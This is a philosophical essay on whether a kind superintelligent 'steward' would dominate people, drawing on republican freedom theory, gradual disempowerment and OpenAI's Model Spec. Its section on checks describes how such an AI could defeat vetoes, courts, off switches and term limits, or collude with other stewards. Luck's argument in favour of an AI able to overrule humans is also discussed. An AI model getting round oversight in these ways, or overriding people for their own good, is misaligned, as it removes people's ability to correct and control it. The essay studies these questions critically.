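The neighbours' reasons matter too. If they bought Ada's bread only out of pity, she would probably be mortified to find out, and the bakery would give her neither recognition nor much sense of contributing. It is better if they like having a baker they know, or if she depends on them in turn for chairs and haircuts. Even then, some people would not find this kind of usefulness enough. Someone who became a baker to feed the hungry will not get the same satisfaction from supplying people who have given up a better loaf to keep the arrangement going.

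If the city's firefighters would arrive ten minutes sooner, the village would be risking lives to keep its volunteers useful, and it should accept the city's offer. For the same reason, no agreement of this kind could give the surgeon her operations back. She may still be able to help frightened patients who want a person to explain the operation and sit with them beforehand. Some would miss her if she stayed at home, but if they all preferred to talk to the steward, it should not send them to her for her sake.

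## Domination: whether people are free under a kind ruler

The townspeople's agreement to buy one another's bread holds only because the steward respects it. If the steward changed its mind, it could leave a free loaf on every doorstep the next morning, and nobody could stop it. Ada, too, controls her savings and her dough only as long as the steward lets her. People are dominated when they are subject to a power that could interfere in their choices and that they cannot control, whether or not it interferes. Many political philosophers think that people under such a power are unfree, however kindly it treats them.

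### Kind masters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry raises doubts about the most familiar view of political freedom, that people are free as long as nobody interferes with what they choose. In its example, a slave owner has a legal right to whip his slaves but generally leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, the slaves have a good deal of it, and a slave becomes freer as he gets better at pleasing his owner. His life has improved, but it seems wrong to call him freer when his owner could still whip him tomorrow.

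On the alternative view, which philosophers call republican because it goes back to ancient Rome, freedom is the absence of domination. Philip Pettit, the Irish philosopher who has done most to develop it, gave three conditions in his book *Republicanism* (1997). One agent dominates another to the extent that:

1. it can interfere with the other;
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis; and
3. the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

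Pettit (2026) says in *Domination and Subordination* that someone interferes by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to do so. The steward could interfere with Ada by cancelling her loan, adding a large fee to it or exaggerating the risks.

"Arbitrary" here means not controlled by the person affected, rather than random or unjust. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When she begs for a drink and he refuses, he interferes without dominating her, because he is following her instructions. If he had taken the key on his own initiative, out of concern for her health, he would be dominating her.

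Pettit cares most about the choices people need to live as equals, such as managing their own affairs, speaking, moving house and making contracts. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere. He calls this the eyeball test.

An unused power can still shape someone's life. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, describe a woman whose husband has a legal right to stop her taking a job but would never use it. She may be certain of this, but employers who are less certain will make less effort to recruit her, so she has less reason to train. Ada would have similar trouble if an oven maker refused her order because it feared the steward would close the bakery.

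A critic can reply that these people only need security against interference, which a steward would provide if everyone could rely on its kindness. Republicans answer that someone with a reliably kind master still has a master. That is true, but it does not explain what the person lacks once everybody knows the master will never interfere. The best explanation resembles the complaint of Bob, the patient whose doctor agreed not to operate only after weighing everything up. Ada chooses the bakery, but the steward has chosen to let her, and its decision is the one nobody can overrule.

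### Sparrow's argument about pets

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Some people like the idea. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that he wanted to be the family pet. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would be a terrible outcome even with kind owners. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument formally, and it runs roughly as follows:

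1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free under domination, so people should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere in people's choices without their control dominates them, even if it never wants to interfere.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and they could not control it.
5. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and they should not want one to exist.

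Sparrow argues that citizens can control a government because, in the end, they could overthrow it. They could not overthrow a superintelligence, so if a friendly one asked them what they wanted and then did it, it would be doing them a favour.

Engineers might instead build a system that could never want to act against people. Sparrow doubts that such a system would be a genuine agent. Luck answers that a decent person cannot want to torture a child for fun, and that nobody thinks this makes her less of an agent. According to Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Pettit has conceded that an inner limit can prevent domination if it disables someone the way a phobia does.

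But benevolence differs from a phobia about interfering, because a steward that loves Ada will want to interfere whenever it thinks doing so would make her better off. To fall under Pettit's exception, the steward would have to be unable to override her even for her own good.

### Luck's reply

Luck asks whether Sparrow's reasoning would also apply to God. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could control such a being or remove it from power. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should hope that no such God exists, which will surprise many believers and some atheists.

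This result is awkward for Sparrow, but it does not refute him. He could accept it, or he could say that a perfectly good God would be worth the loss of freedom, which admits that there is a loss. Luck accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but rejects the premise that they should want to be completely free.

Luck's main example compares two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps people invent technologies that give them endless luxury and slowly corrupt them. To protect their comfort, the people decide to attack every alien civilisation that has, or nearly has, a superintelligence. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better. He concludes that people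 should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while leaving a rightly motivated ruler able to step in when stepping in is right.

The example is convincing about atrocities, but it supports only a narrow power. Nobody is entitled to exterminate aliens, so by preventing this the AI takes away nothing that people had a right to do, whereas Ada's bakery threatens nobody. Luck does say that a ruler must weigh the harm it prevents against the freedom it takes, so it should not step in when a parent scolds a child slightly too harshly, but should if the parent burns the child with a cigarette. Both cases still involve harm to someone else. If "right" also covers what is best for Ada, optimal freedom might leave her no more control over her savings than hard paternalism would.

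Luck also argues from the example of parents. He reports that Anca Gheaus argued in 2021 that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing all of it would sacrifice good care and intimacy. She wants societies to adopt the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" they can.

A steward's power over adults would differ from parents' power over children in several ways. Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. Parents, like the mother in Hinton's comparison, also hold their power only for a time, and courts can remove a child from parents who abuse that power. A steward might have no such limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that children's rights were an improvement because they reduced parents' arbitrary power. So the example of parents justifies domination only where the same care could not be provided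 with less of it. A steward that wanted to control loans would have to show why it could not cure diseases without doing so.

### Whether anyone could be free

A defender of the steward could say that nobody has ever been free in the republican sense. Simpson imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. By republican standards their kindness does not make him free, because they could change their minds. But everyone is in much the same position, since a large enough group of neighbours could overpower anybody. Citizens also need enough collective power to resist their government, and a group with that much power could crush any one of its members.

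Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who might form a gang do not yet have a gang's power. Suppose any two of a jogger's neighbours could attack her if they acted together. Both would have to want to attack her, know that the other wanted to, and have a plan for where to meet. Asking a stranger to join in an assault is risky, so in a decent society most would-be attackers would never find each other. By contrast, if the white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all knew that the others would help to throw out a Black customer, they dominated him even if they let him drink his coffee.

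Another answer, from the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, is that the power to interfere amounts to domination only if it rests on a robust, structural inequality of power. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) defends this account.

These replies work well for neighbours but not for the steward. It needs no accomplices, it knows what it can do, and its advantage over people would be about as robust as an inequality can be.

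A steward might pass Ingham and Lovett's own test more easily. They count a power as sufficiently constrained if nobody would behave differently once it became public knowledge that its holder would never use it. For example, your flatmate could hold you captive, but the law deters this so well that nobody plans around the possibility. If a steward had left people alone for two hundred years, they might stop planning around its power too. The steward would then seem to pass the test, although it could still do everything it could before. That looks like a fault in the test, because people can stop noticing a power for bad reasons as well as good ones.

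Niko Kolodny, another philosopher who thinks republican freedom is unattainable, concludes that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with domination. As Pettit describes his view, people really object to ranking below someone else, and only a human being can be their superior in this sense. On this view, power is also less objectionable if people can easily escape it or it is brief. A steward might then be less demeaning than a human dictator, because people would not rank below another person.

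This argument has some merit, but Pettit points to Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were her only problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps regretting his power. But Nora would still need his permission to live as she liked. And if the steward's builders could direct it, everyone else would have human superiors after all.

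### Checks on a steward's power

An institution can have great power without dominating people. A central bank has wide discretion, but it answers to a legislature that sets its goals and limits its methods. Price and Vold imagine an AI that allocates resources in a health system, taking some discretion away from senior doctors. If the health ministry could replace it next week, the ministry would control it. A steward, however, might be able to defeat every check and choose not to. So it helps to ask whether each check would still work if the steward's wishes changed.

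Republican theorists want officials to give reasons that anyone can examine. If the steward had to explain why it opposed Ada's loan, she could point out that it had used the wrong figure for the rent. Requiring reasons is worthwhile because it would catch honest mistakes like this. But it would not protect her if the steward stopped being benevolent, because the steward could start lying or ignore what she said. People would also find it hard to judge the reasoning of a system that can out-argue champion debaters.

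A right to contest decisions before an independent court would strengthen Ada's answer. But suppose human judges order the steward to release her loan. If the steward could defy them, and obeys every such order only because it wants to, their ruling is in effect a request.

A veto is stronger if the steward needs something that only people have. Suppose it cannot move more than $10,000 without codes from three of five elected keyholders. If it can't discover the codes, it has to persuade the keyholders, who can refuse. If it could crack the codes or talk anyone into anything, they would have a veto only by its permission. An off switch also depends on the steward's permission if the steward leaves the switch alone because it is still unsure what people want.

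Being able to leave protects people from those with power over them. Ingham and Lovett point out that in a perfectly competitive labour market, an employer could not impose a dress code on a worker who disliked it, because the worker would leave for an equally good job. Ada might likewise move to a town that the steward did not run. But unlike an employer, the steward needs nothing from her, so threatening to leave gives her no bargaining power. She would also have to give up her friends and the steward's medicine. And her option to leave is secure only if the steward could not stop her at the border or take over the next town, even if it came to want to.

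Several stewards could restrain one another. Suppose interfering with Ada requires the support of two out of three stewards, and each has a 1% chance of coming to support it. If the three are independent, the chance that at least two do is about 0.03%. If they are copies that share the same flaws, the chance is 1%, the same as with a single steward.

Low odds would not satisfy a republican, however. If two stewards could agree on a plan in a second, they would have the same power as the customers in the café, even if neither wanted to use it. So cooperation would also have to be difficult for them, or they would need strong reasons to oppose each other. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, describes how two parties with equal power can keep each other in check by threatening to retaliate. This could work between stewards, but people have no comparable threat. Bales, in *AI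 Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, suggests that AI systems that care about people might build institutions to limit what any of those systems could do to humans.

Such a balance has an advantage over the other checks because it does not depend on the restraint of the steward that might misbehave, though it does depend on the other stewards. Some republicans would accept protection by allies who side with Ada, while others think she must have some control of her own.

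Finally, the steward's authority could expire every five years unless voters renewed it. This would be a real limit if the steward's access to money and machines ended on the same day and it could not get that access back, but a much weaker one if it could stay in power and merely chose to step down. Voters would also need an alternative to the steward. After six terms, there might be nobody left who could run the power stations, and voters could not realistically refuse to renew.

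Republican freedom comes in degrees, so imperfect checks are still worth having. A check that the steward could defeat only through a year of open conflict leaves people freer than one it could bypass overnight. The steward could also reduce its own power. It could give people control of the payment system, help them design locks it could not open, and hand over the machines it would need to take the system back. Their freedom would then depend much less on its goodwill. But people might have trouble checking that a far cleverer system had given up its power, so it would be safer for the builders never to give it that much.

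### Good government and self-government

A whole people can have a kind master too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a colony whose imperial rulers can do as they like but mostly leave it alone. The colonists revolt, win, and elect a government that passes more laws than the empire did. They now face more interference, but most people would say they have become freer. The English writer Joseph Priestley made the same point in 1769 about the lightly governed American colonies, writing that if Parliament could make the colonists pay one penny, it could make them pay their last.

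Suppose a town has to choose between a park and a car park. The steward knows everyone well enough to predict that 62% would vote for the park, so it cancels the vote and builds the park. The town gets what it would have chosen, but it has not governed itself. A vote would have bound the steward, which can ignore its own predictions whenever it likes. People also change their minds when they argue with one another, and they have little reason to argue if there is no vote.

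A defender of the steward's rule can say that voting gives most people very little control. In a town of 10,000 voters, Ada's vote will almost never change a result, and if she belongs to a permanent minority, her side may lose every time. A steward that gave equal weight to everyone's interests might treat her better. This is a serious objection to simple majority rule. Pettit and many other republicans respond by adding ways for people to challenge decisions between elections, such as courts and public hearings. A steward could help Ada use these without ruling the town, by finding the relevant law and drafting her case.

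Good government may also weaken the habits that self-government needs. Lovett and Pettit argue that people can restrain a government only if protesters can expect others to support them. They doubt that protesters can expect this in countries where people are too frightened to protest, or too comfortable and indifferent to care. An excellent steward would frighten nobody, but it might make people very comfortable. After fifty years without a bad decision, few people would attend a public meeting, and protesters could not expect much support.

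### Losing control without a takeover

Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. It could dominate them, incapacitate them by taking away their ability to build a good life, or disenfranchise humanity by leaving people with no influence over how civilisation develops. Under a kind steward, people might have excellent lives and still be disenfranchised. His paper is about AI systems that seize power, but he notes that people might also lose influence if widespread use of AI made the world too complicated for them to understand or shape.

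Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a related worry in a 2025 paper on what they call gradual disempowerment. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over this work, the need weakens, and people's influence weakens with it. (This is a loss of collective influence, unlike the distorted beliefs and choices that researchers looked for in individual conversations with Claude.)

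A town council could lose control this way through a series of sensible decisions, without anyone seizing power or the council voting to give it up. First it asks the steward to draft the budget. Later it lets the steward approve small contracts, then large ones, because the steward's choices are better and the meetings are dull. After twenty years, the councillors still sign the budget, but none of them can tell whether it is a good one.

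A council can delegate tasks without losing control of them. Most councillors already rely on engineers to tell them whether a bridge is safe, but they can ask other engineers and dismiss the ones they have. So whether the council could take tasks back matters more than how many it hands over. It could test this by preparing one budget in five without the steward, even if those budgets were a little worse.

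A kind steward would keep looking after people who were no longer useful to it, which removes the most frightening part of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. But those people would depend entirely on its kindness, because they could not protect themselves by striking or refusing to pay taxes.

People not yet born also have a claim to be free from domination. Even if everyone alive today gave fully informed agreement to the steward's permanent rule, that agreement would bind only them, and within a century nearly everyone under the steward would never have agreed to it. Nobody agrees to the government they are born under either, but later generations can usually change their government or constitution, which they could not do with a steward built to be permanent.

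People's contentment under the steward would not settle whether they are free, since the steward would have helped to shape it. The present generation may reasonably accept the steward's help for itself, but it should leave its grandchildren a practical way to end the arrangement and the skills to live without it.

### What governments and developers now ask for

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the British Prime Minister's Office. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

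Taken literally, Burnham's principle rules out any steward that people could not overrule, including a benevolent one. It does not specify which humans should have control. If one president or company controlled the steward, humans would be in charge, but everyone else would be subject to their will. A republican would require the people living under the steward to have an equal share in controlling it.

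Three weeks before Burnham's statement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies joined six countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the call includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" but no deadlines or common limits on risk. If a developer decides when testing is appropriate, outsiders can check its systems only with its permission.

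## Which kinds of care a steward should decline

Even a steward that people could overrule would have to decide many times a day how to help them. The table lists ten things it should usually decline to do, even though they could raise the wellbeing people report. If the reason to decline is nearly absolute, hardly any benefit to the person can justify the act without her agreement, but a large enough benefit can if the reason is a matter of weight.

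| Act | How the score rises | What people lose | Reason to decline | What would justify an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting lies | Bad news hurts less | A true picture to plan with | Nearly absolute | She asked for them, or can no longer use the truth |
| Hidden steering | Choices turn out better | Choices that are their own | Nearly absolute | She asked for help towards this goal |
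| Secretly arranged successes | People feel capable | Real achievement | Nearly absolute | She asked for an illusion and understood it |
| Overruling a capable adult | Fewer bad choices | The last word on their own lives | Nearly absolute | A short delay when a life is at stake |
| Trimming desires | Wishes become easier to satisfy | A say in what to care about | Nearly absolute | An informed request |
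| Settling public questions | Better policies, fewer quarrels | Self-government | Nearly absolute | An emergency, until the public can decide |
| Finishing people's tasks unasked | Less frustration | Practice and achievement | Weight | Danger, or a chore nobody cares about |
| Becoming someone's main companion | Less loneliness, at least at first | Time with other people | Weight | Nobody else is available, or she prefers it |
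| Constant monitoring | Fewer accidents | Privacy | Weight | Consent, or a grave risk that milder measures can't reduce |
| Arrangements that nobody can undo | Lasting security | The chance to correct mistakes | Depends on what they close off | They leave people at least as able to choose |

### Deceiving people for their own good

Comforting lies, hidden steering and secretly arranged successes usually work only while the person doesn't know about them, so she can't agree, object or point out that the steward has misjudged her. This problem goes away if she gives permission in advance, as when a smoker asks the steward to trick her into quitting.

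The steward seldom needs to lie, because it can decline to answer. But a refusal can give the answer away. If the steward praises good bakers and tells bad ones that it would rather not say, a baker who gets that reply will know what it means. The steward could ask her beforehand whether she wants its opinion and, if she doesn't, keep quiet about all her loaves, good or bad.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives a good example of what to do instead of lying. Someone who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The model should admit that it can't predict this and offer to talk about how people rebuild trust. It should not say it is sure she will forgive them, even to calm them down.

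If Tom wants to kill himself after a disappointment and only a lie would keep him alive until morning, lying might still be right. The steward should admit the lie once the crisis is over.

### Taking other people's decisions

A steward should not overrule a capable adult, or settle a question that a town should settle for itself, even if it is open about doing so. If the steward blocked Ada's loan and published its reasons, it would still have made a decision that was hers to make.

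In an emergency, the steward may have to act before the people entitled to decide can. Suppose a river is about to flood a low bridge and the council can't meet for six hours. The steward should close the bridge, which the council can reopen when it meets. The decision about whether to build a higher bridge can wait, so the steward should leave that to the council, even if the steward already knows which design is best.

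Reducing someone's desires to fit what is available also takes a decision away from her, but adjusting to a loss can be good for people. A runner who has lost a leg may be much happier once he stops longing for his old races. It is acceptable for a therapist to help him do this because he asked for help and nobody can give him back the leg. If the steward can give someone more options, it should do that first. If Ada has given up on opening a bakery only because the steward controls every lease in town, it should release a lease before it offers to make her content without a bakery.

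### Finishing what someone has started

Most unasked help is welcome, such as switching off an oven that Ada has left on. But suppose she shapes forty loaves by hand one evening, planning to bake them at dawn, and the steward bakes them overnight. It has taken away the part of the work she was looking forward to.

If the steward isn't sure whether someone wants help with a task, it should ask. The question takes only a few seconds, but if the steward finishes a task the person wanted to do herself, it can't give the task back. But it shouldn't ask about every task, because constant questions are a nuisance and people soon start to say yes without thinking.

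### AI companionship

A steward would be a patient companion, available at any hour. Surveys would probably record less loneliness at first, but people might see less of one another.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, compulsive use of the chatbot and emotional dependence on it, meaning a felt need for it and distress without it.

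On average, people became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both results. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and were more dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. The link with dependence was the largest.

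These links don't show that talking to a chatbot makes people lonely. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

The differences between the assigned groups were small. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people using text, on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also 0.07 to 0.11 points less dependent, on a scale from 1 to 5. These advantages faded with heavier use, and heavy use of the neutral voice went with less socialising than heavy use of text. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than a free choice of topic, but 0.06 points less dependent. (The voices also led people to talk for longer. The researchers adjusted for this, which makes even these comparisons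 less clean than a simple experiment.)

Hardly anyone in this trial used the chatbot as their main companion. People used it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day over four weeks, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A person who relies on a commercial companion can likewise lose it when the company withdraws it.

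Fang and colleagues cite several studies that found chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term. But other studies found that some users of Replika, a companion app, came to believe that the chatbot had needs and feelings they had to look after, which can harm their mental health. More recent work suggests that a chatbot's manner affects its users. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cheng and others in which flattering models made people more dependent and less willing to act for the good of others. They also cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and others in which people readily took personal advice from AI but their wellbeing did not improve.

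OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

This evidence supports caution about heavy use, but it is too weak to justify refusing people companionship. A steward should find it easier than a company does to encourage moderate use. Anderson and colleagues point out that retention targets and charging by use reward longer conversations even when a shorter one would be better for the user. The steward gains nothing if Ada stays up until two in the morning telling it about her day. It could be warm without claiming to understand her as nobody else can, and mention that a friend has been asking after her.

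A man of ninety who has outlived his friends and can't leave his bed may have no better company than the steward for most of the day, and it would be cruel to limit their time together. The steward should still help him meet people if he wants to. If a capable adult with plenty of friends simply prefers talking to the steward, it can tell her what she might lose and, if she asks, invite her neighbours to supper. After that it has to accept her preference.

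### Monitoring an old man who lives alone

Samuel is 84, lives alone and thinks clearly, but is unsteady on his feet. Suppose he has a 20% chance each year of a fall he can't get up from. Such a fall has a 10% chance of killing him if nobody knows about it for hours, and a 2% chance if help comes quickly. The steward could give him a wristband that detects falls and records nothing else, or put cameras in every room.

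| Monitoring | Share of falls detected | Samuel's yearly risk of dying from such a fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.00% |
| Wristband | 90% | 0.56% |
| Cameras | 99% | 0.42% |

The wristband gives Samuel about nine tenths of the protection that cameras would. Replacing it with cameras would save about one life a year among 700 people like him, but all 700 would be watched in bed, in the bath and while quarrelling with their children on the phone. Some would stop singing to themselves. Samuel can reasonably think this is worse than an extra 1 in 700 risk of dying each year, and the decision is his.

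The steward should therefore explain the figures and offer the wristband. If he refuses even that, he accepts an extra risk of about 1.4% a year. The steward should let him, and perhaps ask again after his next fall. Nobody is entitled to film him against his will just because his daughter might sleep better if he had cameras.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. If the wristband gives two false alarms a month, only about one alarm in 130 will be a real fall. The steward should first ask Samuel whether he is all right, and send someone if he doesn't answer. OpenAI asks for similar restraint from models that can see through a user's camera. The model should say nothing if someone walks away from a pan on a lit stove, but speak up if black smoke rises from the pan.

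If Samuel developed dementia and kept leaving the gas on, stronger measures could be right without his consent. A valve that shuts off the gas would still be better than a camera in the kitchen, because it protects him without recording anything.

A steward that monitored everyone constantly would learn when each person was tired, lonely or easy to persuade, and could use that knowledge to steer them. Even people who agree to monitoring should therefore be able to limit which records the steward keeps and how it uses them.

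### Arrangements that nobody can undo

The obvious reason to avoid permanent arrangements is that the steward might be wrong. Suppose a permanent arrangement would be worth 10 points a year for 50 years if the steward is right, and −10 points a year if it is wrong. A reversible version would be worth only 9 points a year if the steward is right, because some people would worry about losing it. If the steward is wrong, people would lose 10 points in the first year and then end the arrangement.

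If the steward is right with probability *p*, the permanent version has an expected value of 1,000*p* − 500, and the reversible one has an expected value of 460*p* − 10. The reversible version is better unless the steward is more than about 91% sure. A steward with a good record would often be more confident than that, so its own doubts would not keep it from choosing the permanent version for long.

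A better reason is that permanent arrangements bind later generations, who never had a say. This matters most for arrangements about who holds power and for lasting changes to what people can want, because both take away people's means of objecting. The steward should decline to impose these even when it is sure it is right. Other permanent changes leave people with at least as much control as before. Health workers had wiped out smallpox by 1980, for example, and nobody has less control over their life as a result.

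OpenAI tells its models to favour steps that are easy to reverse, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. It also prefers steps that the model can easily reverse to ones that need extra work from the user. The second preference saves an office worker some trouble, but it would be a poor rule for a steward. If people could undo an arrangement only with the steward's help, they would not be much freer than if it were permanent.

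### What the steward owes Ada instead

A steward that neither blocks Ada's loan nor steers her away from it still owes her a warning before she commits. It should tell her the odds, how it worked them out, and what the shops that survived did differently. Then it should drop the subject unless something important changes, such as a supermarket buying the site across the road.

The steward should also help with her chosen plan as willingly as with one it liked better. It can teach her bookkeeping if she wants to learn, or keep the books for her if she hates it. It might suggest a Saturday market stall as a cheap way to find out whether strangers will buy her bread, but she can ignore the suggestion and still get her loan.

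The steward can give Ada time to reconsider a lease without making her wait to sign it. Suppose anyone who signs a lease can cancel it within 14 days at no cost. Ada can start painting on the first day, and if she cancels in the second week, she loses little more than the paint. A compulsory two-week wait before signing would protect her about as well, but it would also delay people who have no doubts, and some of them would lose the premises they wanted.

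Finally, the steward can help Ada negotiate a way out of the lease. Suppose the rent is $2,000 a month for three years. If she closes after one year, she will have to pay $72,000 in total. With a clause that lets her leave after twelve months for two extra months' rent, she will pay $28,000. The landlord may want something in return, which Ada can weigh against the protection.

This clause makes closure much less harmful, though no less likely. If failure did Ada half as much harm, success would need to do her only half as much good for the bakery to be worth the risk. A steward that worries about Ada's savings can therefore do a lot to protect them without interfering with her decision.

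If the bakery fails anyway, the steward should help her with whatever she tries next, without reminding her that it warned her.

### People who suffer because the steward holds back

Refusing to steer people is easier to defend when the result is a closed bakery than when it is years of suffering. Suppose that 1,000 people a year are about to make a choice that will leave them wretched for a decade, such as going back to a violent partner. An honest warning and an offer of help would change the minds of 300. Hidden steering would change the minds of 950, and they would never know. By declining to steer them, the steward lets 650 people suffer whom it could have protected. Many of them have never thought about autonomy, and some would gladly give up a little of it for ten good years. A critic can say that the steward is imposing an ideal on these people, much as a paternalist would, but one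 that makes them worse off.

The steward can prevent much suffering without doing anything in the table. It can cure diseases, end poverty and give anyone who leaves a violent partner a safe home the same night. This makes the problem smaller, but it doesn't help the 650, because they turn such offers down.

A better reply is that the steward can ask people whether they hold the principle. At a calm time, it could offer to steer everyone away from particular disasters by methods they would not notice. If 400 of the 650 had accepted, the steward could help them with their consent. Some of the other 250 would have refused, and the critic can't say that the steward is imposing an ideal on them. Others would never have answered, and the steward shouldn't treat their silence as permission to deceive them. A few people who would have accepted will therefore suffer for ten years because they didn't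 reply.

The rule is harder to accept when the stakes are higher. Suppose Ada has an infection that will kill her within a week, and one injection would cure it. She understands this and is not in despair, but she refuses the drug because her religion forbids it. The reasons for stopping Tom don't apply, because she doesn't expect to change her mind. Doctors generally accept such refusals from competent adults, and the steward should too.

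The argument for injecting Ada while she sleeps is that she would gain fifty years of life, and losing those years is a serious loss even if consent matters. But everyone would then live under a steward that drugged people in their sleep whenever it judged the stakes high enough. This objection is weaker if the steward would do it only once in a generation and nobody would ever find out. The case against the injection then rests entirely on the claim that Ada's life is her own, and a reader who is not persuaded by that claim will find no other argument here as strong as the one for giving her fifty more years.

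Some people would ask the steward to manage their lives. Suppose Ben is tired of making decisions and wants it to choose his meals, his job and his holidays. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals. Ben has consented, and refusing him for the sake of his autonomy would itself be paternalistic. The steward should agree with him on what it may decide, what it must ask about and when the arrangement ends.

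The steward should not promise to ignore him if he later wants to stop. Mill thought a contract to sell oneself into slavery should have no force, because it gives up the freedom that justifies letting people make their own contracts.

Even if Ben has the right to stop, after fifteen years he may be so out of practice at deciding for himself that he renews the arrangement without thinking. The steward could suggest that he make his own decisions for one month a year. If he says no, it can't insist without overruling him, and he may end up as dependent as if it had taken over by force.

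Clara is ambitious and unhappy, and asks the steward to make her content with gardening and reading. Since she has asked, the steward would not be deciding for her what to care about. But the Clara who then judged whether the change had been a good idea would already be content. The steward could make a change that wears off after three months. Clara would then have her ambition back, remember what contentment was like, and be able to choose again. If she still wanted the change, the steward should help her.

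This solution fails if the only available change is permanent. It also does not address what happens if almost everyone makes the same choice as Clara. Nobody will notice when the steward goes wrong if the whole town has stopped minding anything. That is a good reason for some people to stay discontented, but it is hard to see why Clara should have to be one of them.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

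OpenAI wrote its Model Spec for assistants that don't control anyone's loans, but its rules cover many of the same acts. OpenAI added a rule on the scope of a model's actions in September 2025 and one on relationships a month later. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced extra safeguards for users aged 13 to 17, because teenagers' developmental needs differ from adults'. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. None of the main changes OpenAI listed concerned adults' autonomy or reliance.

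The rule on scope is the strictest limit on overruling people. A model working on a long task must agree with the user on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask, and then stay within those limits unless the user approves a change. OpenAI writes that "No exceptions apply", even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest. A steward following this rule could not move Ada's savings into a pension for her own good unless she had authorised it.

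OpenAI's rule on relationships forbids a model from having any kind of relationship with a user that undermines their ability or wish to have relationships with people. For example, if a user is thinking of dropping all their friends, the model shouldn't suggest that they rely on it instead. OpenAI also makes as many of its instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

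One of OpenAI's examples is close to Ada's case. A user who is fed up with a job plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter, but has said earlier that saving for a home is a priority. OpenAI wants the model to point out the conflict before it drafts the letter, and counts writing the letter without comment as a mistake. The warning is useful, but holding back the letter puts a small obstacle in the user's way, and the model could provide both at once. OpenAI does say that the model should respect the user's decision once they understand the concern.

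Honesty has weaker protection, because developers (businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) can override the rule against lying with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company tells a chatbot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and Fred tells a customer it isn't sure whether it does. That deception is minor, but whoever held the developer's position over a steward could order comforting lies for a whole population. Only the person who would hear the lie should be able to lift a steward's ban on lying.

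OpenAI's rules also prohibit the steward's basic task, since models must never act directly to benefit humanity unless someone explicitly instructs them to. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, which it does not want models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, which is partly a target.

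An assistant that follows these rules may warn Ada about the bakery once she mentions it, but it will not look for people in trouble. This protects people from care they don't want but does little for someone who needs help and never thinks to ask. A steward could decline all ten acts and still approach that person to offer help.
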